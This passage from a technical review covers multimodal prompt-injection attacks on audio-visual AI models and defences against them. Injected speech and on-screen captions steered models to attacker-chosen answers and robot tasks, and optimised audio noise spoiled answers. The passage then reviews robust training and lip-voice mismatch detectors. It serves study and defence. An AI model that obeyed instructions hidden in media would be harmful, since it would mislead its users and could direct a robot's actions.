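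On WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos, the voice said "The answer is" followed by the text of the option the attacker had chosen. On MMA-Bench, where the model must identify what it sees or hears from a list of 49 categories, the voice named the wrong object. The table shows how often the models gave the attacker's answer, in per cent. Even without an attack, the models sometimes chose that answer on WorldSense by mistake.

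| Model | Year | WorldSense, no attack | WorldSense, voice | WorldSense, on-screen text | MMA-Bench, sound questions, voice | MMA-Bench, sound questions, on-screen text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2025 | 17.7 | 60.6 | 73.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2026 | 14.6 | 48.3 | 49.8 | 6.2 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2026 | 9.5 | 43.4 | 56.7 | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 10.0 | 32.2 | 41.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

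The attack on WorldSense gives the attacker control over the model's answer. The added voice lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy by 32.1 percentage points and raised its rate of giving the attacker's chosen answer by 33.9 points, so the chosen answer accounts for nearly all of the lost accuracy. On MMA-Bench's sound questions, accuracy fell by 10.7 points, but the rate of giving the chosen answer rose by only 6.7 points. The rest of the drop came from other errors, which would count as successes for an attacker who only wanted the model to be wrong.

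On-screen text was more effective than the voice against all four models, both on WorldSense and on MMA-Bench's questions about sound and picture. A caption can therefore mislead some models even about the sound. On the picture questions, text succeeded 50.3% of the time against Qwen2.5-Omni but only 2.6% against Gemini 3.7 Flash. *Tri-PvP* also found that written statements in an image had more influence than spoken ones.

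When the voice and the text named the same wrong object, Qwen2.5-Omni gave that answer to 83% of MMA-Bench questions. When they named different objects, it chose the one in the text more often than the one in the voice (57.6% to 20.5% on questions about the picture). Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely followed either on questions about sound, choosing the object in the voice 5.5% of the time and the one in the text 3.7%.

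The high success rates on WorldSense depend on the attacker knowing the question and its options. Someone who uploads a video usually won't know what others will ask about it. Naming a wrong object, as was done on MMA-Bench, requires less knowledge but hardly affected the newer Gemini models.

The attack's success also depends on what the voice says. In a separate comparison on WorldSense, Qwen2.5-Omni gave the attacker's answer 17.1% of the time after unrelated speech, 23.2% after "The answer is B", and 64.0% when the voice recited the option's text. The rate rose to 81.8% when another language model wrote a phrase of up to ten words for each question. These phrases also worked on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which gave the attacker's answer 61.4% of the time.

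Most of these tests used a loud voice that played throughout the clip. Chen and Ghadiyaram also asked 16 people to rate clips at lower volumes and compared their ratings with Qwen2.5-Omni's answers.

| Volume of added voice | Ratings that noticed it (%) | Ratings that understood every word (%) | Attacker's answer chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muted | – | – | 18.3 |
| 0.05 | 22.7 | 0 | 21.9 |
| 0.25 | 69.6 | 4.3 | 32.3 |
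| 2 | 100 | 82.6 | 54.7 |

A voice that most people missed had only a small effect. At a volume of 0.25, most people heard something but few could follow it, and the attacker's answer became 14 points more common. So a listener may notice that something is wrong with a clip without knowing what answer the attacker wanted.

In another experiment, Qwen2.5-Omni had to choose a robot's next task from ten options, using two camera images and a spoken instruction. The attack left the real instruction in place and added a competing one. The model chose the attacker's task in 50 of 200 trials when the competing instruction was only spoken, and in 140 when it also appeared as text in the front camera's image. An unrelated sentence had no effect on its choices. No robot carried out the chosen tasks.

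Telling the model to ignore instructions inside the video reduced the attack's success rate on WorldSense only from 60.6% to 58.8%. Fine-tuning the model on clips with misleading speech reduced the rate to 52.0%. Fine-tuning on clean clips alone reduced it to 58.3%, so about six points of the improvement came from the clips with misleading speech. The added voice had almost no effect on PandaGPT (2023), probably because that model can barely process speech.

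### Optimised noise in the soundtrack

Injected speech works through the meaning of its words. *SoundBreak* instead adds optimised noise to the soundtrack and leaves the picture and question unchanged. The attacker needs full access to the model. The researchers computed one perturbation and reused it across many clips, which is harder than tailoring the noise to each clip but more practical. An attack counts as a success if it turns a correct answer into any wrong one, so the published success rates don't measure how well an attacker can choose the answer.

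The most effective single objective targets the audio encoder $f$. It looks for noise $\delta$ that makes the features of the altered sound point in a different direction from those of the original sound $x$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{f(x+\delta)\cdot f(x)}{\|f(x+\delta)\|\,\|f(x)\|}$$

This expression is 1 when the two sets of features point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The objective doesn't use the question or the answer. On VideoLLaMA 2, it turned 89.1% of correct answers into wrong ones in AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos. Directly lowering the probability of the correct answer did so for only 10.3%. Combining all six of the paper's objectives gave its highest success rate, 96.0%.

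The combined attack reduced VideoLLaMA 2's accuracy on AVQA from 95.6% to 3.9%. A model that merely couldn't use the audio would normally do better than that by guessing, so the noise must have pushed the model towards wrong answers, or perhaps towards answers that didn't match any of the options.

The noise is louder than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes successful attacks with low distortion and a signal-to-noise ratio above 0 dB, but the ratio was −1.8 dB for the encoder attack and −6.2 dB for the combined attack, whose noise had about four times the power of the original sound. The most successful attack with a ratio above 0 dB increased the model's attention to the sound and worked 56.2% of the time. Even its noise was almost as powerful as the original sound.

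The layers where these attention attacks work best fit the earlier evidence about how the models use sound and picture. Increasing attention to the sound succeeded 39.8% of the time when the attack targeted layers 1 to 10, but only 2.0% of the time for layers 19 to 28. Reducing attention to the picture worked best in layers 11 to 18. Qwen2.5-Omni likewise attended to sound mainly in its early layers and to video in its middle and later ones.

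The attacks transferred poorly between models. The next table gives the percentage success rates of the attack that lowers the probability of the correct answer.

| Noise computed on | Tested on VideoLLaMA 2 (2024) | Tested on Qwen2.5-Omni (2025) | Tested on Qwen3-Omni (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 10.3 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.0 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.8 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

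This attack is weak even on the model it was computed for, so the table doesn't show how well a strong one would transfer. For the encoder attack, the paper instead compares internal features, whose similarity fell to 0.50 on VideoLLaMA 2's own encoder but only to between 0.62 and 0.75 on three others. When the researchers computed the same kind of attack directly on Qwen3-Omni, the similarity stayed at 0.93. The 96% success rate therefore applies to one model from 2024, and the paper's results for the newer models are much weaker.

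The attacks' success also depended on the type of sound. The combined attack that spoiled 96.0% of the answers in AVQA spoiled only 13.8% on questions about musical performances. Injected speech transfers much more easily, because any model that can interpret the words can respond to them.

### From scene answers to transcripts

The only experiments here that produced transcripts were the check on Qwen3-Omni's hearing and a separate test in *SoundBreak* on Whisper (the 2022 version), which uses no video. Two of the attacks succeeded against Whisper more than 97% of the time, but its errors mainly depended on how badly the noise distorted the recording. Strong noise can therefore ruin a transcript, as ordinary noise can, but it gives the attacker no control over the words.

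Injected speech is a distraction when a model is answering a question about the scene, but a model meant to transcribe all audible speech should include it. An attack on transcription would succeed only if the transcript replaced the real speaker's words with the injected ones or attributed the injected words to the wrong person. Chen and Ghadiyaram's success rates don't measure either outcome.

On-screen text is more relevant to manipulated video because it was the only attack here that changed only the picture. Captions in ordinary videos usually match the speech, so a general model may learn to use them when a word is hard to hear. A false caption could then make the model transcribe "million" as "billion", which false lip movements cannot do. This would probably work best on noisy recordings. On-screen text attacks worked on questions about scenes, which makes this plausible, but those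 tests did not ask for the speaker's exact words.

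## Which training and fusion methods make models more robust?

Most defences for audio-visual speech recognisers deal with accidental problems, such as a hand over the mouth, poor focus or a noisy room. Developers either add such problems to the training clips or build models that weight sound and video according to their changing quality. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from noise optimised to cause errors, addresses deliberate attacks. Zhang and colleagues developed a version for sound and video together, but they tested it on recognising events rather than speech.

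### Noisy sound, missing streams and covered mouths

Developers can train a model on damaged clips while keeping the correct transcript as the target. They mix babble or music into the sound, replace the whole audio or video stream with zeros, or cover or blur the mouth. This teaches the model to get the right words from whatever remains.

Training a model only for noisy sound can leave it vulnerable to damaged video. In *Watch or Listen*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) damaged random stretches of both sound and video in LRS2 clips, then tested two audio-visual models trained only on intact video. Both did worse than a sound-only model at every noise level. V-CAFE, which uses the lips to clean up noisy sound, did worst between −5 and 5 dB, presumably because the covered lips led it to correct the sound wrongly.

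Modality dropout, which AV-HuBERT's designers used in pre-training, prepares a model for a microphone or camera that fails completely. Suppose training keeps both streams with probability $p_{av}$, only the sound with probability $p_a$ and only the video with probability $p_v$. It then minimises

$$L = p_{av}\,\ell(a,v) + p_a\,\ell(a,0) + p_v\,\ell(0,v)$$

where $a$ is the sound, $v$ the video, 0 a blanked stream and $\ell$ the error on the correct transcript. In the tests described earlier, models trained on some silent video coped best without sound, but blanking only the video increased the bias towards sound. The formula also has no term for a voice paired with lips that say something else, so a model can learn to ignore a black screen without learning to ignore false lips.

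Hong and colleagues covered mouths during training as well. They pasted pictures of everyday objects, such as cups and fruit, over the lips in 80% of clips, and blurred the video or added random noise with a probability of 30% each. Without this training, covering and blurring the mouth raised the word error rate (WER) of a standard audio-visual model, the Conformer, by 5.1 percentage points in clean sound. After the training, the model's WER on such clips was 5.0%.

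On LRS2, even after retraining, the audio-visual Conformer given damaged video did worse than sound alone at all three noise levels between −5 and 5 dB, with a WER of 20.15% against 17.58% at −5 dB. This contradicts the paper's statement that all the retrained audio-visual models beat sound alone in that range. The test clips also contained the same kinds of objects, blur and noise as the training clips, so these results don't show how the models would handle new kinds of damage.

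### CAV2vec: predicting one stream from the other

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Corrupted Prediction for Learning Robust Audio-Visual Speech Representation*, did test new kinds. Their model, CAV2vec, starts from the large AV-HuBERT and adds a training stage before the tuning for transcription. This stage uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher:

1. The student receives a video without its sound. Objects, blur or random noise damage 10% to 50% of its length.
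2. The teacher receives the intact sound of the same clip, without the video.
3. At each damaged frame, training pushes the student's features towards the teacher's.
4. The same exercise runs in the other direction, with noisy sound for the student and intact video for the teacher.

If $\tilde a$ and $\tilde v$ are the damaged streams, $f_\theta$ the student and $f$ the teacher, the two losses are

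$$L_{\text{lips}\to\text{sound}} = \sum_{t\in C_v} \big\| f_\theta(0,\tilde v)_t - f(a,0)_t \big\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sound}\to\text{lips}} = \sum_{t\in C_a} \big\| f_\theta(\tilde a,0)_t - f(0,v)_t \big\|^2$$

where $C_v$ and $C_a$ are the damaged frames in each stream. The teacher doesn't learn from these losses directly. Its weights follow the student's slowly, by the rule $f \leftarrow \eta f + (1-\eta) f_\theta$, with $\eta$ rising from 0.99 to 0.999. The student meanwhile continues with exercises like those in AV-HuBERT's pre-training, in which it fills in hidden stretches of both streams.

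Kim and colleagues fine-tuned CAV2vec and the models they compared it with for transcription on the same kinds of damaged clips. They then tested the models on LRS3 with objects and noise, which were used in training, and with hands over the mouth and pixelated frames, which were not. The table gives WERs in per cent, averaged over four types of background noise at levels from −10 to 10 dB. AV-data2vec is related to AV-HuBERT and is also trained with a teacher model.

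| Model | Extra stage used damaged clips | Objects and noise | Hands | Pixelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-HuBERT | No extra stage | 6.0 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| AV-HuBERT | Yes | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| AV-data2vec | Yes | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| CAV2vec | Yes | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

The fairest comparison is with the second row, where AV-HuBERT was trained on the same damaged clips for the same number of steps but with its usual objective. That extra training lowered its WER by at most 0.3 points. CAV2vec's objective lowered WER by a further 0.7 points for each of the three kinds of damage, including the two new ones.

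The gains were largest in heavy noise. With hands over the mouth and babble at −10 dB, CAV2vec had a WER of 26.6%, compared with 32.0% for AV-HuBERT without the extra stage. CAV2vec also did better with new background noise, recorded in cafés, stations and other real places. In that noise, with hands over the mouth, its WER was 4.3%, compared with 5.4% for AV-HuBERT.

CAV2vec seems to improve on AV-HuBERT mainly by combining sound and picture better. Both models had a word error rate (WER) of 35.6% on pixelated video alone. On sound alone in babble, CAV2vec had a WER of 35.2% and AV-HuBERT had 35.8%. The gap was wider when the models were given both the pixelated video and the sound in babble, with a WER of 9.4% for CAV2vec and 10.6% for AV-HuBERT.

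The damage in these tests left much of the speech visible. With hands over the mouth, AV-HuBERT's WER on silent video rose only from 28.7% to 37.2%. The tests therefore show how well a model handles interruptions, which is easier than handling a picture that misleads it throughout the clip.

The results labelled "clean" still use damaged video, so the paper has no direct measurement of how much accuracy CAV2vec loses when both streams are intact. In those results, CAV2vec's WER was 1.5% and AV-HuBERT's was 1.6%. CAV2vec was also slightly more accurate on intact sound alone and on intact video alone, so a large loss is unlikely. Increasing the damage in training to half the video and 70% of the sound lowered the average WER from 5.1% to 4.7%, but raised it from 1.5% to 1.6% in clean sound. The extra training stage took 8 to 10 hours on four graphics processors, about 2% of the computation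 used to pre-train AV-HuBERT.

Kim and colleagues didn't consider an attacker, and their objective might help one. It trains the network to infer the matching sound from a speaker's mouth. When the lips clearly form the word "fat", a network that does this well would produce features that fit "fat", whatever word is in the audio.

### Scoring the streams as the clip plays

Reliability scoring tries to identify damage while the model is running. Hong and colleagues' AV-RelScore, one of the recognisers that Lin and Harte tested, has a small network for each stream that gives every feature in every frame a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The model then changes the features $f$ to

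$$f' = f + f \odot s$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its own score. A score of 1 doubles a feature, while a score of 0 leaves it unchanged. A completely unreliable stream therefore still enters fusion at half the strength of a perfectly reliable one, although later attention layers can reduce its influence further.

In Hong and colleagues' examples, the video's scores fell when an object covered the lips and fell less when it lay beside them. But the scores improved accuracy only slightly. On LRS2 clips with damaged video and sound at −5 dB, adding attention between the streams lowered the Conformer's WER from 20.15% to 13.70%, and adding the scores lowered it further to 13.36%.

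AV-RelScore lost no accuracy on intact clips, where its WER was 4.1% on LRS2 and 2.8% on LRS3, compared with 4.7% and 3.2% for the Conformer. But damaged video could still make it less accurate than a sound-only model. On LRS3 with clean sound, AV-RelScore had a WER of 2.95% when the mouth was covered and the video was noisy, compared with 2.53% for the sound-only model.

The scores may not work on damage the model wasn't trained on. Kim and colleagues rebuilt AV-RelScore on top of AV-HuBERT and tested both on LRS2. With the familiar objects and noise, the scores lowered the average WER from 7.2% to 6.8%. They raised it from 7.3% to 7.7% with hands and from 7.3% to 7.6% with pixelation. On LRS3, the scores made almost no difference in any of the three tests.

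### Letting each stream adjust the other

Xue, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AD-AVSR*, use each stream to refine the other. The sound helps select which of nine regions in the video features matter most. The lips help calculate a mask with values between 0 and 1, which the model applies to the sound by the same formula as AV-RelScore. The model then compares each moment of sound with each video frame:

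$$\beta_{ij} = \frac{(v_i W_v)\cdot(a_j W_a)}{\sqrt{2D}}$$

Here $v_i$ and $a_j$ are the video and sound features at moments $i$ and $j$, $W_v$ and $W_a$ are learned matrices, and $2D$ is the number of features. The model sets negative values to zero, rescales the others into shares and removes links with a share below 0.095, so only the remaining links carry information from one stream to the other.

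On LRS2 at −5 dB, the baseline had a word error rate of 24.9%. The mask alone lowered it to 22.4%, the choice of regions alone to 20.2% and the removal of weak links alone to 16.3%. All three together lowered it to 9.4%. The mask, which is the explicit reliability estimate, contributed least, as in AV-RelScore.

Xue and colleagues then covered the mouth or added noise to the video. At −5 dB, the WER rose from 9.4% to 9.5% in either case. With clean sound, it rose from 2.4% to 2.5% with a covered mouth and to 2.8% with visual noise. These small increases could mean that the model handles damaged video well, that the damage was mild, or that the model gets little information from the lips. A test with blank video would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

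AD-AVSR needs only 2.3% more computation than its baseline. It has 90.1 million parameters, 22% more than the baseline's 74.1 million, though the paper's table gives the increase as 31.6%. On intact clips, its WERs of 2.4% on LRS2 and 2.0% on LRS3 equalled or beat those of the models it was compared with.

Removing weak links gives only limited protection against mismatched lips. The threshold applies to shares, which measure how well two moments match compared with others in the same clip, so lips from another sentence could keep their best accidental matches. The model also adds each stream's own features back after the exchange, so video with no surviving links can still affect the transcript. Because the lips help set the mask on the sound, false lips might weaken a clear voice. Xue and colleagues tested neither false lips nor an attacker who knew how the model worked.

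They also mention AVLR, an earlier system that redraws a covered mouth before recognition.

### Routing between audio and visual experts

Kim (2025), in *Scalable Frameworks for Real-World Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, a doctoral thesis by the first author of the CAV2vec paper, shifts the balance inside the decoder. The model, MoHAVE, has eight small networks called experts in each decoder layer, divided into an audio group and a visual group. For each token $x$, it picks one expert from each group and combines their outputs:

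$$y = q_A(x)\,E_A(x) + q_V(x)\,E_V(x), \qquad q_A + q_V = 1$$

A router, another small trained component, sets the weights $q_A$ and $q_V$. Training removes the sound or video from some clips, and an extra loss pushes the router to favour the audio group when only sound is present and the visual group when only video is present. When both are present, the router can set any balance, and it gave more weight to the visual group in heavy noise.

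In babble noise, the smaller version of MoHAVE performed about as well as the large AV-HuBERT while using 189 million parameters at a time instead of 477 million. The larger version needs about 22% more computation than the large AV-HuBERT. These tests used noise in the sound but not the picture, and did not include an informed attacker.

The router can't completely block bad video, because the token $x$ already mixes sound and video when it reaches the experts. Even the audio group therefore receives visual information. The thesis also proposes a system that keeps separate transcripts of the sound and the lip movements, and uses predicted reliability masks to guide a language model in correcting them.

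### Systems that replace bad sound

Some systems assess the sound and then rely on the video to make up for its faults. Cheng, Tan and Zhu (2026), in *DoubleHelix*, calculate a damage score $d$ between 0 and 1 from the sound alone. They use it to mix the original sound features with repaired ones, which the model creates with help from the lips. The share of repaired features is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5(d-0.5)}}$$

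At −5 dB, the damage score was about 0.85, which gives $w = 0.85$, but the paper reports a share of about 1.0. A damage score of zero would still give a share of 0.08.

The WER at −5 dB was 11.6% with this adjustable repair, 12.5% with constant repair and 12.4% with none. On clean clips, DoubleHelix's WER was 0.68%, compared with 0.72% for an earlier system with the same encoders and language model. The tests used only babble noise and intact video. If the video showed false lip movements, the repair could add the wrong sound to the audio features. V-CAFE's poor results with covered mouths show that this type of design can fail.

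Razlighi and colleagues let their system replace the damaged sound with silence. With babble at −20 dB over the whole clip, choosing between the damaged sound and silence lowered the word error rate to 49.8%, compared with more than 100% for the generator alone. But silence would also remove any remaining sound that could show the lip movements were false.

*VSRo-200* (2026), a study of Romanian speech, weights the audio and video streams by how uncertain each one's predictions are. In babble noise at −5 dB, adding video this way lowered the word error rate of a fine-tuned Whisper from 137.05% to 38.59%.

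### Why sharp false lips score well

A reliability score based on picture quality can't tell whether sharp lips show the right words. Suppose a system gives the sound a reliability $r_a$ and the video a reliability $r_v$, and weights the video by

$$w_v = \frac{r_v}{r_a + r_v}$$

The voice says "pat", and the system has to choose between "pat" and "fat". It calculates

$$S = (1-w_v)\log\frac{p_{\text{sound}}(\text{pat})}{p_{\text{sound}}(\text{fat})} + w_v\log\frac{p_{\text{video}}(\text{pat})}{p_{\text{video}}(\text{fat})}$$

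and writes "pat" if $S$ is positive. In this invented example, noisy sound has a reliability of 0.6 and gives "pat" a probability of 0.70. Clean sound has a reliability of 1 and gives "pat" 0.99.

| Sound | Video | Video reliability | "Pat" from video | Video weight | S | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Real lips, sharp | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 2.16 | pat |
| Noisy | Real lips, blurred | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.73 | pat |
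| Noisy | Synthetic lips saying "fat", sharp | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.63 | −1.52 | fat |
| Clean | Synthetic lips saying "fat", sharp | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.83 | pat |

The score works as intended on the blurred video, cutting its weight to 14%. The synthetic lips are as sharp as the real ones, so they receive the highest possible reliability and the same weight of 63%. In the noisy clip, the system would have to give them less than about 22% to keep "pat". With clean sound, the system still recognises "pat" in this example, but only because the sound supports "pat" more strongly than the lips support "fat".

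Weighting by certainty has the same weakness, because the model is equally certain whether the video leads it to give "fat" or "pat" a probability of 0.95. An attacker can also produce convincing false lip movements, as Wang and colleagues' lip generator showed.

### Adversarial training, tested on events

Training on blur and random noise doesn't prepare a model for optimised noise. Adversarial training instead attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it to give the correct answer anyway:

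$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\delta_a,\,\delta_v}\; L\big(F_\theta(x_a+\delta_a,\; x_v+\delta_v),\, y\big)$$

The inner step searches for the most harmful perturbations within the budget, and the outer step adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce the harm.

Zhang and colleagues first designed stronger attacks, then used them in training. Their models recognise events in Kinetics-Sounds, which has about 15,500 ten-second clips. The combined attack maximises

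$$L_{\text{class}} - \lambda_1 L_{\text{time}} - \lambda_2 L_{\text{match}}$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss and the two $\lambda$s set the strength of the other terms. $L_{\text{time}}$ measures how much the average sound and picture features vary during the clip. Lowering it steers the noise towards features that stay the same from moment to moment, which other models are also likely to use. $L_{\text{match}}$ is the cosine similarity between the sound and picture features, so lowering it makes the two streams disagree. While calculating the noise, the attack also scales, masks, blurs and mixes the input so that the result depends less on one exact clip.

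Both additions helped the noise work on other models. When Zhang and colleagues computed the noise on one of eight models and tested it on all eight, the combined attack succeeded 95.2% of the time. Noise computed on seven of the models always succeeded against the eighth. The one-step attack described earlier transferred much less well.

The noise also transferred to the language model VideoLLaMA 2. Zhang and colleagues asked it to name the main source of sound in 100 attacked clips. The combined attack succeeded on 74 and the best earlier attack on 41. They don't report how often the model was wrong on the unaltered clips, so the difference of 33 between the attacks is more informative than the 74.

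Attacking every frame separately during training would be slow, so the defence divides a clip into segments, computes one perturbation from a sample of frames in each segment and applies it to the whole segment. Training also follows a repeating curriculum, in which each cycle begins with weak attacks, computed from few frames in few steps, and with few of the fusion layer's neurons switched off. As the cycle continues, the attacks grow stronger and training switches off more neurons.

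In a separate experiment on one model, using 20% of the frames and masking 20% of the parameters raised the rate of successful defence by 3.8 points over ordinary adversarial training. Varying both ratios between 5% and 20% raised it by as much as another 1.4 points, but fixing them at 5% weakened the defence.

In the main test, the attacker had full access to each defended model and used the combined attack. The methods that trained on attacked clips did 10.9 points better than those that didn't, which included Tian and Xu's defence. The new method beat the next best by 2.28 points on average, and by 2.2 points on a second dataset, which has 685 music videos.

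This is the only evaluation in this section with an informed attacker. But the defended models had trained on the same type of attack that the test used, so a different attack might succeed more often. The attack also changed both streams, so the test does not show how well the defence would protect a model when only the video changes. The paper's text does not give the defended models' accuracy on unaltered clips, so any loss of accuracy there is unknown.

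Applying the method to speech would require an attack on whole transcripts and much more computation. An ordinary ten-step attack adds about ten forward and backward passes to every training step, so CAV2vec's extra stage would take about four days instead of 8 to 10 hours, although Zhang and colleagues' shortcuts could reduce this. The training would also protect mainly against small perturbations. Replacing a mouth changes many pixels by far more than that, so defending against false lips would also require checking whether they match the voice.

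## Can a system detect that the lips and the voice do not match?

Researchers have built many detectors that compare a speaker's lips with the voice, mainly to expose forged videos. In the researchers' own tests, the best recent detectors catch more than nine in ten mismatched clips, but they miss more when the fakes are made with unfamiliar software. A speech recogniser could use such a detector to decide when to ignore the video. Whether this would improve its transcripts depends on how common manipulation is and how noisy the sound is.

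### Why good timing proves little

SyncNet's synchrony score measures whether the mouth moves at the same moments as the voice. According to *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation* (2025), it is good at detecting unrelated sound, as in a dubbed film. It is much weaker against lip-sync software, because developers design that software to fit lips to sound and often use SyncNet to measure their progress. Some recent generators score far higher than real video. *LiveSync* (2026) still uses two SyncNet measures to rate the new generator it presents. The score also changes with the cropping of the mouth, the brightness and the video encoding, so a threshold that suits one camera may not suit another. DARE showed that optimised noise can fool it too.

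To change a transcript, an attacker must make the lips show different words from the voice, but the mismatch can be very short. Suppose the attacker replaces "pat" with "fat" in a copy of the soundtrack, uses a lip-sync program to generate lip movements that match the copy, and then restores the original sound. The lips would match the voice in all but a few frames, and a synchrony score for the whole clip would barely change.

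### From closed lips to two transcripts

A system can detect a mismatch in content by comparing the speech sounds in the voice with those visible on the lips. In *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Phoneme-Viseme Mismatches*, Agarwal, Farid and colleagues checked only whether the lips closed for "m", "b" and "p", as they must when a person makes those sounds. In genuine videos, the lips closed for 99.7% of 1,582 such sounds. In four sets of lip-sync fakes, they closed for 18.7% to 90.9%, depending on the set.

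This rule would detect the McGurk pairing of a "ba" voice with "ga" lips. But the genuine videos contained only about 0.7 of these sounds per second, so a short clip provides little evidence. With 30 seconds of video and a person judging the frames, the method identified nearly all the fakes in three of the sets and wrongly flagged 4% of genuine videos.

In *Lost in Translation*, Bohacek and Farid (2024) extended the comparison to every word. They transcribed the sound with a speech recogniser and the silent video with a lip reader, then compared the two texts. The texts differed significantly more in lip-sync fakes than in authentic videos.

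Lip-reading errors limit this method because they make the texts differ even when nobody has altered the clip. Omni-AVSR, for example, had a word error rate (WER) of 26.8% on silent LRS3 video. If a lip reader misreads each word independently at that rate, its transcript of a genuine 20-word sentence will typically contain about five wrong words, give or take two. Replacing all the speech would make nearly all 20 words differ, which is easy to notice. Replacing one word would add at most one difference, which would be hard to distinguish from the lip reader's own mistakes. The method also can't detect a change from "pat" to "bat", because the two words look the same on the lips.

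In *DiMoDif*, Koutlis and Papadopoulos (2024) measured how the length of the manipulated part affects detection. They counted the edits needed to turn the transcript of the lip movements into the transcript of the audio, divided by the combined length of the two, and flagged clips with a high score. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.933 on FakeAVCeleb, where the whole clip is manipulated, 0.778 on LAV-DF, where only part of each fake is manipulated, and 0.628 on AV-Deepfake1M, where the manipulated parts are on average half as long as in LAV-DF. Some genuine clips also had very different transcripts.

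Their own detector compares the internal features of the lip reader and the speech recogniser within short stretches of the clip, instead of comparing their finished texts. Its AUC was 0.997, 0.998 and 0.963 on the same three collections when it was trained on labelled fakes from each. When the researchers trained it on FakeAVCeleb and tested it on AV-Deepfake1M, the AUC was only 0.540, close to chance.

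### Traces of editing or real disagreement?

A detector trained on fakes can succeed by recognising traces of the software that made them, without comparing lips and voice. Deshmukh, Hambarde and colleagues tested this in *Are DeepFakes Realistic Enough?* (2026) by pairing genuine speech with genuine video from a different recording. They gave these pairs to three detectors trained to label the sound and the video as real or fake. Overall accuracy fell from 87–99% to 69–80%. Part of that fall was inevitable, because the detectors had no label for a mismatch between two genuine recordings.

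One detector, FGMDF, must have labelled nearly all the mismatched pairs as genuine, because its F1 score for genuine clips fell from 0.92 to 0.18 while its scores for the three kinds of fake hardly changed. The researchers only trimmed, looped or slightly changed the speed of the sound to make it the right length, so the lips and words can't have matched, although the paper describes such pairs as free of detectable lip-sync errors. FGMDF was evidently not checking whether the lips and words matched.

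*Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (Zong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces SyncSpeech, a dataset built from LRS3 that helps separate traces of editing from disagreement between lips and voice. It has two main kinds of fake. Spliced clips keep the original video but replace the soundtrack with other speech. In the rest, Wav2Lip also redraws the mouth to fit the new speech. Half of each kind use the same speaker's voice, so a detector can't identify those fakes by a change of voice. The researchers trained their detector on 20,000 real and 20,000 fake videos and tested it on 320 real and 1,280 fake ones, using two-second clips.

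The detector turns the sound and the mouth into matching sequences of features, $a_t$ for the sound and $v_t$ for the lips at moment $t$. In its full version, it combines them as

$$c_t = [\,a_t;\; v_t;\; a_t \odot v_t;\; |a_t - v_t|\,]$$

The third part is large where the two sets of features agree, and the fourth is large where they differ. The detector summarises and classifies the clip only after this step. A simpler version just places $a_t$ and $v_t$ side by side. Sentence-level versions summarise each stream over the whole clip before combining them, which loses the order of events, so lips that form "red at C" and a voice that says "C at red" would have similar summaries.

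The table gives the percentage of clips that each method flagged as manipulated, averaged over same-speaker and different-speaker fakes.

| Method | Real clips | Spliced sound | Wav2Lip | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full face, sentence level | 18.8 | 18.8 | 19.8 | 0.5075 |
| Lips, sentence level | 6.9 | 6.3 | 82.8 | 0.7410 |
| Full face, frame by frame, full version | 54.1 | 59.1 | 58.0 | 0.5297 |
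| Lips, frame by frame, simple version | 0.6 | 92.7 | 88.6 | 0.9885 |
| Lips, frame by frame, full version | 1.9 | 92.8 | 93.9 | 0.9872 |
| Full version with pre-trained encoders | 0.9 | 95.8 | 94.2 | 0.9943 |
| SyncNet | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.7 | – |
| Ten human viewers | 8.4 | 87.5 | 36.1 | – |

AUC rose from 0.5075 to 0.9885 with two changes combined, from the full face to the lips and from sentences to frames, and neither was enough alone. The sentence-level lip model caught most Wav2Lip clips but flagged spliced clips no more often than real ones, so it had apparently learned to recognise redrawn mouths. The frame-by-frame models also caught the spliced clips. Because the video in those clips is genuine, this is much better evidence that the models compare lips with voice.

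Zong and colleagues changed the speed of some replacement speech by up to 20% to make it fit, which could leave traces in the fake soundtracks that a model could use as a shortcut. But the sentence-level lip model received the same soundtracks, and they did not improve its performance on spliced clips, so such traces probably don't explain much of the result.

People noticed most spliced soundtracks but missed nearly two thirds of the Wav2Lip fakes. The spliced clips are more relevant to transcription because their lips show different words from the voice. Wav2Lip makes the mouth match the new soundtrack, so a recogniser would usually transcribe that soundtrack correctly, even if the video misleads viewers.

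The comparison with SyncNet is less convincing. SyncNet flagged about three quarters of the real clips and hardly more of the spliced ones, although it should detect unrelated sound best. Two-second clips may be too short for it, or the researchers' version may have worked badly. Their own detector caught only 82.8% of fakes from Video-Retalking, a generator absent from its training data. The tests did not include noisy sound or compressed video, and the fakes replaced all the speech in a clip rather than a single word.

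### Which stream is false?

Even a perfect mismatch detector couldn't show whether it was the lips or the voice that had been changed. Some detectors therefore analyse the sound and the picture separately, and *AV-FABLE* (Huang, Au and colleagues, 2026) found that sharing information between the two can lead to the wrong answer. Its dataset has 16,650 pairs of videos, typically about a minute and a half long. One video in each pair contains short edits to the sound, the picture or both, and the other is unedited but has gone through the same processing.

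In one test, researchers replaced only the speech in the videos. One detector had separate outputs for sound and picture, but its two halves exchanged information through attention. Its picture output flagged 4.6% of the unedited versions and 11.8% to 15.1% of the videos with new speech, depending on the speech generator, so the change in sound was causing false alarms about the picture. A detector with fully separate halves flagged the picture in 2.9% of both sets.

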